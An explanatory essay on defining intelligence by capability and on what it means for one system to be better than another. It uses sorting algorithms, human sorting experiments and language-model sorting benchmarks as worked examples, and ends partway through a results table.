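# Defining intelligence as a capability, and what it means for a machine to be better than a person

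## Defining intelligence by what a system can do

Intelligence, in one common use of the word, is a capability, something a system can do well or badly. A capability in this sense is what a system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, which may differ from what it did on one occasion. Psychologists test people for intelligence, biologists test animals, and since the mid-twentieth century computer scientists have asked whether machines could have it too, perhaps more of it than people do. Much of the vocabulary of artificial intelligence (AI) rests on comparisons between machines and people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes, and then criticises, the usual scheme, in which narrow AI does a fixed set of tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly human-level across a wide range of domains, and superintelligence exceeds human intelligence in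 practically all of them. Whether such comparisons can be true depends on what "more intelligent than a person" means, and some critics hold that it means nothing definite.

Sorting is a much simpler capability than intelligence, and both people and machines have it. A sorting program takes a list and returns the same items in order. If it does this correctly, people accept that it sorts without asking whether it "really" does, and if it sorts the same lists faster than another program, they call it better at sorting. The proposal is to treat intelligence the same way, by specifying a task and checking how well each system does it. The system that does the task better then counts as more intelligent in that respect.

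*Algorithmic Intent*, an essay by Zack M. Davis (2020) on the web forum LessWrong, imagines a person new to computers who refuses to define even sorting by what a system can do. This person says that a woman tidying her bookshelf intends to put the books in order, whereas a computer intends nothing and so does only "artificial sorting". Davis grants that the woman sees the spines of the books, looks forward to finding them more easily, and makes her comparisons in a different sequence than a program would. He still thinks it silly to define sorting by these differences, because the woman, a punched-card machine and a program all turn an unordered collection into an ordered one, and theorems about sorting hold for all of them. Davis was writing about whether words like "intent" and "learning" apply to machines, and he did not extend the argument to intelligence. It does not automatically extend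 that far, because anyone can check that a list is in order, but people may disagree about what counts as an intelligent answer.

One of the differences does affect the work. If somebody scrambles the shelf while the woman is out of the room, she comes back and sorts it again. Most sorting programs would not detect a change to a part of memory they had already processed, and would return a wrong list. A definition based on results can account for this without mentioning intentions, because sorting under interference is a harder task than sorting alone, and the woman can do it.

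### Functional definitions and functionalism

A functional definition identifies a thing by what it does, regardless of what it is made of or how it works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mousetrap, which may use a sprung metal bar on a wooden platform, glue or poison, as long as it can catch or kill mice. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) proposes a functional definition of intelligence that an observer could test from outside and that allows for degrees. It argues that philosophy and psychology have tied their definitions to living creatures, and that such definitions will not be rigorous enough for machines. The functional approach predates computers, and *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024), which studies sorting programs as a minimal case of problem-solving, credits the psychologist William James with a definition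 of intelligence that did not depend on brains or an evolutionary origin.

A functional definition of intelligence is easily confused with functionalism, which is a theory about the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to. Pain, for example, tends to be caused by bodily injury, and tends to cause wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and the desire for the pain to stop. On this view, anything with a state that plays that role is in pain, whether it has neurons or silicon. Someone who defines intelligence functionally makes no claim about what mental states are, and can consistently believe that machines have none.

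Functionalism also takes account of a system's internal states, whereas a functional definition of intelligence does not. In an early version of the theory, the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the internal states of an idealised computer, each defined by its links to inputs, outputs and other internal states. Two systems could therefore behave alike and still differ in their mental states. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) blurs this distinction when it presents functionalism as the view that a system is intelligent if its input–output relations match a human's, and names Putnam among its sources. That view is closer to behaviourism, the earlier doctrine that statements about mental states are really statements about dispositions to behave. One standard objection to behaviourism is that a skilled actor can learn to behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any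 pain.

An actor can behave as if in pain without being in pain, which is a serious problem for defining pain by behaviour. This is hardly a problem for defining sorting by behaviour, because someone who pretends to sort but returns every list in perfect order has sorted the lists. Much of the argument about machine intelligence is about whether intelligence is more like pain or sorting in this respect. Philosophers have invented cases to explore this question, such as a machine that looks up each of its answers in an impossibly large stored table.

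Under a functional definition of intelligence, saying that a machine outperforms people at some piece of mental work leaves open whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it feels like to be the machine. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French organisation, allows that a system could be highly intelligent without being conscious, or conscious without being particularly intelligent.

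### Three attempts at a definition

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is the most famous functional treatment of machine intelligence, and it avoids defining intelligence. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because answering the question by the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to running an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, so the machine has to pass for a human being in typed conversation, which is roughly what people now call the Turing test.

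The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view implies that you can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He thought there was some mystery about consciousness, but that his question could be answered without solving it.

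The game does not settle how to treat a machine that thinks well but not in a human way. Turing called this a very strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game satisfactorily. Success is therefore much more informative than failure. The limitation is more serious than he acknowledged when the aim is to compare machines with people, because the game can show that a machine is better than a man at seeming human, but not that it is better at anything else. Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

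The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that takes in signals from its surroundings and acts on them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases this definition on features common to ten definitions from psychologists. The common features were an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success and therefore of a goal, and a strong emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not know in advance everything it will encounter. The definition deliberately leaves out reasoning, planning and memory. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities like these, and they allow that quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect.

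The wording does not settle which environments count or how much each one counts, so Legg and Hutter specify both with a formula. It is also vague about time. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes errors that the adult would avoid, so the answer depends on whether the agent must cope at once, after a little practice, or eventually. Given enough time, a system might succeed by trying a vast number of possible solutions, which need not take much intelligence. Legg and Hutter favour adapting as quickly as the problem permits. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) finds that the definition is also harder to apply to intelligent behaviour that has no well-defined goal, environment or reward.

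The psychologist Steven Pinker gave another short definition in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He suggested that intelligence is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He used basketball to show why the goal and the environment both matter. The same strategy is intelligent if the team wants to win but stupid if it is trying to lose, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules.

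Pinker's definition does not include the "wide range" condition. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so his definition offers no way to rank two systems that are good at different things. It is also less purely functional than it looks. By "use information" he meant performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, which is a condition on the mechanism that produces a system's behaviour. The definition would seem to exclude a system that achieved the same goals in some other way, however well it did.

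### The full form of a comparison

All of these definitions need filling in before anyone can use them to rank two particular systems. Written out in full, a comparative claim looks like this:

*A is better than B at task T, on inputs D, by measure M, with resources R.*

A and B are the systems being compared. T specifies which inputs may occur and which outputs count as correct. D is the set of cases used for the comparison, including how often each kind of case occurs. M is the quantity used to rank the performances, such as time, error rate or cost. R is what each system may use, including time, memory, tools and help from others.

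Whether Carla is a better driver than Dev depends on the task, the inputs, the measure, the resources and the condition of each driver. Suppose that Carla has driven a taxi for twenty years and Dev races cars at weekends. Dev is better at getting round a circuit, but the task might instead be taking passengers to an address. The inputs matter for that task, because Carla is quicker in the city centre, where she knows every one-way street, while Dev is quicker among the villages where he grew up. Even in the city centre, the measure can change the result, because whoever takes the fewest minutes may also have the most accidents. The resources matter too, since Carla's memory for streets gives her a large advantage when neither driver has satellite navigation and perhaps none when both do. Her condition also matters, because she drives less well after a twelve-hour shift than she did that morning.

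A definite version of the claim would be that Carla takes fewer minutes on average than Dev to carry passengers between addresses in the city centre on weekday mornings, when both drivers are rested and use the same model of car without navigation. This could turn out to be false, and two people who disagreed about it would know which trips to time.

People don't talk like this, and often they don't need to. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander breaks the claim "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" into narrower claims about free weights, boxing, wrestling and grip, and then into particular tests of grip on particular dates. Tyson would presumably win them all, so the short sentence does no harm. But if the comparison is with Arnold Schwarzenegger, one man may box better and the other lift more. Alexander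 concludes that there is then no objective answer to who is stronger. The omitted terms matter when the winner depends on how they are filled in.

In 1950 Turing made a forecast that came close to the full form. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He specified the task, the measure and the resources. He defined the inputs more loosely, as whatever an average interrogator chooses to ask, and used a fixed threshold instead of a rival B. By contrast, he considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

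### What "incoherent" can mean

People who object to comparing machine and human intelligence often call the comparison incoherent. They can mean at least three different objections by this, and a good reply to one may not answer another.

The complaint may be that nobody has said what would make the claim true or false. "Carla is a better driver" has this fault until somebody supplies the missing terms. Pinker makes the same complaint about descriptions of AGI as "smarter than humans in every way", which he calls circular because they rely on an unexplained "smarter". Whoever makes the claim has to supply those terms, and the complaint stands until they do.

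Or the complaint may be that measurement is impractical. Carla's average time over every pair of addresses in the city, at every hour of the week, is clearly defined, but nobody is going to drive all those trips. A sample of them would give an estimate with some margin of error, which makes the answer less certain but doesn't make the question meaningless. The two complaints are easy to confuse. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* warns that without an agreed definition, "is this system intelligent?" is an "untestable question". The word "untestable" suggests a measurement problem, but the question lacks a truth condition, which no improvement in testing could supply.

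Finally, the complaint may be that no possible machine could make the claim true. Turing's paper contains an example from his earlier mathematical work. Suppose that a machine must answer, for any machine described to it, whether that machine will ever reply "Yes" to any question. This task is precisely defined, yet every digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some of these questions wrongly or not at all. The claim that some computer does the task perfectly therefore could not be true, but its meaning is clear. The proof requires this, since nobody can show that nothing fits a description without knowing what it would take to fit. In the same way, anyone who sets out to prove that no machine could be more intelligent than a person has to give the phrase a meaning first. Computers can also still be compared at a task that none can do perfectly, because one may answer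 more of the questions correctly than another.

Pinker and Aaronson partly talk past each other for this reason. Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". Aaronson replied by describing an imaginary machine that he thought almost anyone would call superintelligent, while admitting that he had no principled definition of the term. An agreed example would show that something could count as a superintelligence, but it would do much less to show that the word has a meaning. Pinker answered that only a criterion for intelligence could tell anyone whether the example counted. Even a criterion would not show that such a machine will be built. Alexander similarly cautions at the end of his post that his argument makes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become clever enough to build cleverer ones, a coherent idea but does not show that it will happen.

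## Stating the task and the measure, with sorting programs as the example

Sorting is simple enough that anyone can state every part of a comparison between two programs, starting with the task. A sorting program receives a list and must return a list that meets two conditions. The output must contain the same items as the input, each appearing the same number of times, and no item may come before a smaller one. Both conditions are necessary. A program that returned its input unchanged would meet the first, and a program that always returned an empty list would meet the second, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

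The task has to specify the order that defines "smaller." Someone sorting names has to decide whether to order them by surname or first name. If they sort by surname and two people are called Smith, the two conditions allow either to come first, so a user who wants tied names to stay in their original sequence has to add a third condition. A program that ignored this condition would be faulty for that user, though correct for someone who doesn't care how ties are ordered.

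### Two ways to sort five numbers

Princeton University's *2.1 Elementary Sorts* describes insertion sort as the method that people often use to arrange a hand at bridge. The program takes the items one at a time and puts each into its proper place among those it has already sorted. To find the place, it compares the new item with the sorted ones from right to left, and stops when it meets one that is no larger. On the list 5, 2, 4, 1, 3 it starts with the 5 and continues like this:

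| Next number | Compared with | Sorted part afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 2 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

That makes nine comparisons.

Merge sort, as Sedgewick and Wayne (2023), in *2.2 Mergesort*, set it out, divides the list into two halves, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. The dividing stops at single items, which need no sorting. To merge two sorted lists, the program compares the first remaining item of each and moves the smaller one to the output. When one list runs out, the rest of the other follows without any more comparisons. The same five numbers divide into 5, 2, 4 and 1, 3, and the merges go as follows:

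| Lists merged | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 1 | 2, 5 |
| 2, 5 and 4 | 2 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2, 4, 5 and 1, 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Merge sort therefore needs seven comparisons to sort this list, fewer than insertion sort needs. Anyone who accepts the number of comparisons as the measure must agree that merge sort does better here.

### The fewest comparisons that could be enough

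We can also work out a limit on how well any program could do, including programs that nobody has written. Five different numbers can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and each order needs a different rearrangement, so the program has to tell them all apart. A comparison shows only which of two items is smaller. One comparison can separate the possible orders into two groups, two comparisons into four, and *k* comparisons into at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Six comparisons give at most 64 groups, which is too few for 120 orders, while seven give up to 128. So no program that relies on comparisons can guarantee to sort five numbers with fewer than seven comparisons.

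There are *n*! possible orders of *n* items (*n* factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*), and a program that makes at most *k* comparisons can sort them all only if 2<sup>*k*</sup> is at least *n*!. In the worst case, it therefore needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons, rounded up, which is 22 for 10 items and about 8,530 for 1,000 items.

The bound rules out anything lower, but it does not guarantee that some program reaches it. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that a method published in 1959 reaches it for lists of up to 11 items. For 12 items the bound is 29 and the true minimum is 30. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had conjectured that 16 items could be sorted in 45 comparisons, which is the bound. Stober and Weiß disproved this by an exhaustive computer search. Sorting 16 items in 45 comparisons would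 require a first comparison that, whatever its result, left a problem solvable in 44 more, and the same would have to hold at each later step. The search found no such first comparison, so 16 items need 46. It required a machine with 768 gigabytes of memory, which suggests how hard it can be to find the best possible performance even on a task this well defined. Ranking two existing programs is much easier, since it only requires counting the comparisons each one makes.

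The bound also depends on what the programs may use. Suppose the items are exam marks from 0 to 100. A program can keep 101 tallies, go through the list once adding each mark to its tally, and then write the marks out in order. It never compares one mark with another, and on a long list it takes far fewer steps than the bound seems to require. The theorem covers only programs that learn about the order by comparing items, so the two are consistent. The tallying program relies on the items being small whole numbers and would be useless for sorting surnames.

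### A thousand numbers

The gap between the two methods is much larger with 1,000 numbers in random order. In insertion sort, each new number passes about half of the numbers already sorted, and on average about 500 numbers have been sorted by then, so the program makes roughly 1,000 × 250 = 250,000 comparisons. Princeton University gives the general figure as about *n*<sup>2</sup>/4. Merge sort needs about ten levels of merging for a list of this length, because doubling 1 ten times gives 1,024, and each level takes fewer than 1,000 comparisons. Merge sort's exact maximum for the whole list is 8,977 comparisons, which is close to the lower bound.

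The order reverses if the list is already sorted. Insertion sort then compares each new number with its neighbour, finds that the neighbour is smaller and goes on to the next, which makes 999 comparisons in all. Merge sort still carries out every merge and needs about 5,000. *O-notation in algorithm analysis* (2013) tabulates the best and worst cases for decks of cards, and the following figures come from its table:

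| Cards | Insertion sort, best | Merge sort, best | Merge sort, worst | Insertion sort, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 192 | 321 | 2,016 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 5,120 | 9,217 | 523,776 |
| 4,096 | 4,095 | 24,576 | 45,057 | 8,386,560 |

In every row, merge sort's range of comparisons lies inside insertion sort's. Someone who knows nothing about the lists can expect merge sort to need fewer comparisons, but someone who knows that they are nearly in order, such as an address book with one new entry at the end, should expect the opposite. Virginia Tech's *Internal Sorting* explains that insertion sort's good performance on favourable lists can speed up other methods, including quicksort, which divides a list into small and large values. A program can therefore combine the two methods, leaving the last stage to insertion sort when the list is almost in order.

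### A faster machine

Most users care more about time than about the number of comparisons, and time depends on the machine as well as the program. Suppose insertion sort runs on a machine 1,000 times faster than the one running merge sort. To work out which finishes first, we assume the lists are in random order, running time is proportional to the number of comparisons, and a comparison takes the same time in both programs on the same machine. We count merge sort's comparisons as *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*, a slight overestimate.

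If the unit of time is one comparison on the slower machine, merge sort takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* units. Insertion sort makes *n*<sup>2</sup>/4 comparisons, but the faster machine makes 1,000 of them per unit, so it takes *n*<sup>2</sup>/4,000 units. The two times are equal when *n* = 4,000 × log<sub>2</sub> *n*, which is at roughly 64,000 items, since log<sub>2</sub> 64,000 is almost 16. With 1,000 items, insertion sort on the fast machine is about 40 times faster. With a million items, merge sort on the slow machine is about 12 times faster.

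The figure of 64,000 depends heavily on the assumptions. If copying items doubles the time merge sort spends on each comparison, the crossing moves up to about 136,000. If the lists arrive in reverse order, which is the worst case for insertion sort and a rather easy one for merge sort, it falls to about 14,000. For lists that are already sorted there is no crossing, because insertion sort is faster even on the same machine. But for random lists, a crossing exists however fast the faster machine is, because *n*<sup>2</sup> eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. If one machine were a million times faster than the other, the crossing would be at about 107 million items.

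Princeton University's *2.2 Mergesort* makes the same point with a laptop and a supercomputer 10,000 times faster. It estimates that sorting a billion items would take the supercomputer a week with insertion sort and the laptop 18 minutes with merge sort, and concludes that "Good algorithms are better than supercomputers." This is a sound lesson for programmers, but it omits the length of the list, which determines which machine finishes first. At the same assumed speeds, the supercomputer with insertion sort would sort 10,000 items about 13 times as fast as the laptop with merge sort.

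These cases compare programs together with the machines they run on. The supercomputer won at 10,000 items because of its hardware, so its win is not evidence that insertion sort is the faster method. To compare the methods, you have to run them on the same machine or count something that does not depend on the machine. You can count comparisons, for example, but that leaves out the time programs spend moving items. According to lecture slides from Princeton University, quicksort is faster than merge sort because it does less of this other work, even though merge sort is close to optimal in comparisons.

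### Memory, and which lists to expect

Merge sort, as Sedgewick and Wayne write it, copies the items into a second array as long as the first. As Allison notes in *Insertion Sort*, insertion sort needs only a few extra memory locations, however long the list is. A device with room for 1,500 numbers can therefore sort a list of 1,000 with insertion sort but not with this version of merge sort, even though merge sort would need some 240,000 fewer comparisons. If we specified the task and the measure but not the memory, we would choose the wrong program for this device.

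The inputs need at least as much care as the resources. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, observes that for almost any two programs and any measure, each does better than the other on some inputs. Ranking them therefore requires reducing their many results to something simpler. Computer scientists usually compare each program's worst result on inputs of a given size, and by this rule merge sort is better than insertion sort. A good worst-case result holds for every user, which helps whoever writes a programming language's standard sorting routine, because they cannot know what lists users will sort.

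Ranking sorting programs by their average number of steps sometimes gives a different winner than ranking them by their worst case. Quicksort's step count usually grows about as fast as merge sort's, but on unlucky lists it grows with the square of the list's length. A company that sorts its records overnight may reasonably prefer the method that is usually faster, while the designer of a machine that must finish each sort before a deadline may prefer the one with the better worst-case guarantee. Calculating an average also requires specifying how often each kind of list occurs, and Roughgarden warns that programs designed for one assumed distribution can do badly on any other.

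Looking only at the worst case can also lead to the wrong choice. Roughgarden's best-known example is linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The simplex method, from the 1940s, routinely solves such problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. The later ellipsoid method has a far better worst case but is not competitive in practice. A user who went by the worst case would choose the ellipsoid method and wait longer for nearly every answer.

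In another of his examples, the candidates cannot be ranked by their worst case until the inputs are described more closely. A computer keeps some blocks of data, called pages, in a small fast memory, and when it needs a page that is not there, it must discard one to make room. One rule discards the page that has gone unused for longest, and another discards the page that arrived first. An adversary who knows the rule can always request the page just discarded, so in the worst case every rule fails on every request. Real programs, however, tend to return to pages they used recently. If the analysis reflects this by limiting how many different pages a program may request within a short period, the first rule is provably the best possible and the second is not.

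### When the comparisons are unreliable

All of these results assume that each comparison gives the right answer. David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, dropped that assumption in *Beyond efficiency* (2013). He tested quicksort, merge sort and bubble sort on shuffled decks of 52 cards, and made the component that compares cards give a random answer 10 per cent of the time. Bubble sort makes repeated passes through a list and swaps neighbouring items that are out of order. It is slow, and programmers generally regard it as a poor method. Ackley scored each final deck by adding up how far every card was from its proper position, so a perfect deck scored 0 and a completely reversed one scored 1,352.

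Averaged over 1,000 decks, bubble sort left the cards much closer to their proper order than quicksort or merge sort did. Ackley published the main result as a chart. Beechly (2024) reran the test in *tensort*, a programmer's collection of sorting methods, and got average errors of 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort. A deck in random order scores about 900 on average, so merge sort did most of the sorting but left each card about four places from its proper position.

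According to Ackley, bubble sort withstands errors because it is inefficient. It compares the same cards repeatedly, so a later comparison often repairs an earlier mistake, and it moves a card only one place at a time, so a single mistake does little damage. The efficient methods make each comparison once and may move a card a long way based on the result.

Repeating comparisons can make the efficient methods more reliable. When Ackley had quicksort and merge sort make each comparison six times and take the most common answer, they became competitive with bubble sort. He called this a "cheap hack" because it works when the mistakes are independent, and real faults often come in runs. So he also made the faulty component repeat its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's passed 550 and merge sort's passed 650, and both still exceeded 250 with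 the repeated comparisons. The case for repetition is stronger on long lists. On 52 cards it uses up most of merge sort's saving in comparisons, but on a long list merge sort would still make far fewer comparisons than bubble sort.

The extra time bubble sort needs for its accuracy also rises steeply with the length of the list. On 2,048 items with the 10 per cent fault, Beechly measured an average error of 707 for bubble sort and 319,199 for merge sort. Bubble sort took 67 seconds, and merge sort took less than three thousandths of a second. Whether the accuracy is worth the extra time depends on how much harm a misplaced item does.

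In *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009) expected slower sorting methods to be more reliable and found that this was only roughly true. They added random noise to the values before each comparison, so that mistakes were likely between close values and rare between distant ones. Bubble sort was again more accurate than merge sort. But insertion sort was both slow and inaccurate, because one wrong comparison could put many other items out of place. Extra comparisons make the result more accurate only if the program makes them where they can correct a mistake.

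Ackley also changed the task in his test without mentioning it. Under the original two conditions, a deck with two neighbouring cards exchanged is as wrong as a deck in reverse. To say that bubble sort did better, he needed a score for being nearly right, and the choice of score can decide the winner. Elmenreich and colleagues also tested two methods that rank items as if they were players in a tournament: the Swiss system used in chess, and a series of knockouts that finds each place in turn, from first down through the top half. The Swiss system did better when the score covered the whole ranking, but when only the top half counted, the knockouts were the better choice, though they needed slightly more comparisons.

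Other sorting tasks have no final correct list. *Naively Sorting Evolving Data is Optimal and Robust* (2024) considers items whose true order keeps changing while the program works, as the ranking of sports teams might during a season. The program must keep its list close to the current order, and a naive method is optimal for this task. A ranking of programs that sort items whose order is fixed does not carry over to it.

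### Better on everything

Program A dominates program B if it is at least as good on every input and measure under consideration and better on at least one. Someone choosing between them then has no reason to pick B, whichever of those measures they care about. In the experiments by Elmenreich and colleagues with 50 items and 10 per cent noise, merge sort on average made fewer comparisons than insertion sort and left a more accurate list, so it dominated insertion sort on those two measures. It also dominated selection sort, heap sort and quicksort, though not bubble sort, which was slower but more accurate.

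A claim that one program dominates another holds only for the inputs and measures considered. Merge sort dominated insertion sort when we compared averages, but it no longer does if already sorted lists count separately or if memory becomes a third measure. Adding an input or a measure can remove dominance, but it can't create dominance when each program already does better on something. The more inputs and measures we add, the less likely it is that either program dominates.

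Course notes from the University of Virginia say that some algorithms are "strictly better" than bubble sort, meaning that they are faster, use less power, are simpler and take up no more space. This is a good example of how to make such a claim, because a reader can check each of the four measures. Ackley's result does not contradict the claim, since accuracy under faulty comparisons is not one of those measures, but it shows that the claim does not extend to every measure someone might care about.

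Improving a program does not necessarily help it dominate. A programmer could have merge sort check, before each merge, whether the two halves are already in the right order, and skip the merge if they are. It would then make 999 comparisons on a sorted list of 1,000 numbers, the same as insertion sort. But on the same list with its two middle numbers swapped, insertion sort needs 1,000 comparisons and the improved merge sort about 1,500.

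No sorting program that relies on comparisons can dominate all the others, even if comparisons are the only measure. For any order in which 1,000 numbers might arrive, somebody could write a program that first checks for exactly that order, which takes 999 comparisons, and uses merge sort if the check fails. The program would be slightly wasteful on nearly every list, but no program could use fewer comparisons on the list it was written for. A program at least as good as all of these specialised programs would have to sort every possible list in 999 comparisons. Any comparison sort needs at least about 8,530 in the worst case, so no such program can exist.

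Programs can sometimes meet a looser standard. Roughgarden describes some that, on every input, come within a constant factor of the best any program could do on that input. He calls this essentially the strongest kind of optimality one could hope for, and says such programs exist for several problems in geometry. Another program may still be faster on a particular input, by up to that constant factor.

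### Whether plain "better" means anything

People say that merge sort is better than insertion sort without saying on which lists or by what measure. The claim that merge sort made fewer comparisons on a particular list is exact, and anyone can check it by counting. The claim that it is better on every list and by every measure is just as clear, but false.

There is a case for calling the sentence "merge sort is better" meaningless. Merge sort wins on a random list of 1,000 numbers but loses on a sorted one or when memory is short. If a speaker can make the sentence true or false by choosing the list, "better" seems to express little more than approval.

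But by that argument, "It is raining" would be meaningless too, since it is true in some places and false in others. The sentence just needs a place and a time, which are normally clear from the conversation. "Better" likewise needs a task and a measure. When a lecturer tells a class that merge sort is better, the students understand that the lists are long, that nobody knows their order in advance, and that speed is what counts. The lecturer chooses those terms, but the sentence is true only because merge sort is in fact faster on such lists.

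Choosing the task and the measure doesn't let someone justify any result they like. In the noisy test, selection sort made more comparisons than merge sort and left a less accurate list. It is worse however we weigh comparisons against accuracy, so anyone who calls it the better method must have a third consideration in mind, and we can ask them to name it. Speed also doesn't make a program a better sorter if it loses items from the list, because it doesn't do the task.

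When someone says only "better", the context therefore has to supply the task and the measure. Suppose one programmer says merge sort is better and another says insertion sort is. If the first means for long random lists and the second means for short lists that are nearly in order, both can be right, and they will stop disagreeing once they describe their lists. If neither has particular lists in mind, their claims are as incomplete as "Carla is a better driver", and running the two programs again won't settle the disagreement.

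## Carrying the comparison from sorting lists to people and cognitive tasks

A person can replace one of the two programs in a sorting comparison, as long as the person and the remaining program do the same task and are scored on the same measure. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 3,450 people a task that a program could also do. Each participant saw six images with a hidden order and chose two at a time to compare. If the pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for establishing the order with fewer comparisons, and their scores had a theoretical maximum of 1.

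The first 150 participants worked alone. On average they succeeded in 6.45 of their ten scored trials, and their mean score was 0.33. The researchers could identify the method used by only 66 of them. Of these, 26 used selection sort, which in this task compares every pair of positions once and so always takes 15 comparisons. Another 20 used gnome sort, which works like insertion sort but moves each image into place by swapping it with its neighbours. For six items, gnome sort takes 5 to 15 comparisons, and about 11 on average if they start in random order, so it dominates selection sort when only comparisons are counted.

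A program that ran selection sort would score 0.55 on this task, so it would do better than the average person working alone. We can say this without knowing how the other 84 people chose their comparisons.

The remaining participants came in eleven further generations, and each could learn from people in the generation before. In ten populations, participants could see how well those people had scored before choosing whom to learn from. Gnome sort dominated eight of these populations, and the average score over the last four generations was 0.514. In the other ten populations, the scores were hidden. Selection sort, which is easier to describe and copy, dominated nine of them, and the average was 0.433. Both averages are below 0.55, although some participants who could choose their teachers scored above 0.6. Whether people beat the program therefore depends on which people we mean and what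 help they have had. People who practised alone for 52 trials still did worse than those who could choose a good teacher.

Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025), in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, gave a similar task to 123 children aged four to ten, who had to arrange six cartoon bunnies by height. All the children managed this in practice trials when they could see the bunnies. When a wall hid the bunnies, and the children could learn about their heights only by comparing pairs, they got the order right in 39 per cent of trials. Random choices would have got it right in as much as 20 per cent, because out-of-order pairs swapped automatically. Some children found selection sort without any teaching. The children could reliably sort six objects that they could see, but not six that they couldn't, so a description of their capability has to include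 whether the objects are visible.

### How sorting time grows in people

Computer scientists judge a sorting program largely by how its running time grows with the length of the list. Haridi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of mental computation in a sorting task*, tried to measure the same thing in people. Participants saw between one and seven coloured rectangles and sorted them by height in their heads. When they finished, they pressed a key, the rectangles disappeared, and they had to give the sorted position of one of the colours. In other trials the rectangles were already in order and only needed memorising. The researchers subtracted the time for these trials from the time for the scrambled ones to estimate how long the sorting took.

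They recruited 103 adults online and analysed the results of 73, after excluding 21 whose accuracy was below 75 per cent and nine with incomplete data. Sorting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of rectangles, *n*. Growth in proportion to *n* log *n*, as in merge sort, fitted the data about equally well, and seven rectangles are too few to tell the two apart. Growth with the square of *n* fitted much worse. If the linear and *n* log *n* curves agree at seven rectangles, sorting 1,000 would take 143 times as long on the linear curve and about 507 times as long on the other. Neither is a sensible forecast for someone who has to hold all the rectangles in mind. Timing both would show whether people are faster than a program at sorting seven rectangles, but the experiment gives no basis for extending the result to long lists.

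If people do sort in linear time, that doesn't violate the lower bound on comparisons. The heights rose in equal steps, so someone who knew the range of sizes could put each rectangle almost directly in its place, much as a program can tally exam marks without comparing them. Haridi and colleagues modelled their participants with this kind of method.

Their participants also noticed, without being told, that in some blocks of trials the question at the end was always about the tallest rectangle. They got faster in those blocks, with a larger saving on longer sequences, because finding the tallest rectangle is easier than sorting them all. People can change tasks partway through a test, while a sorting program would keep sorting, so an experimenter could be wrong to treat people's times as sorting times.

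### Language models and long lists

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece after training on a very large amount of it. It can sort a list by writing out the sorted version, without running a sorting program. Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, tested seven models in this way on 1,440 lists of between 2 and 256 items, including whole numbers, decimals, English words and random strings of letters. He scored the order of each output and whether it contained the same items as the input, which are the two conditions in the specification of sorting, and added a third score for keeping to the format of a list in the programming language Python. The results on the basic tasks were as follows, with 1 as a perfect score:

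| Model | Order | Same items | Format | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.931 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.978 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.901 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
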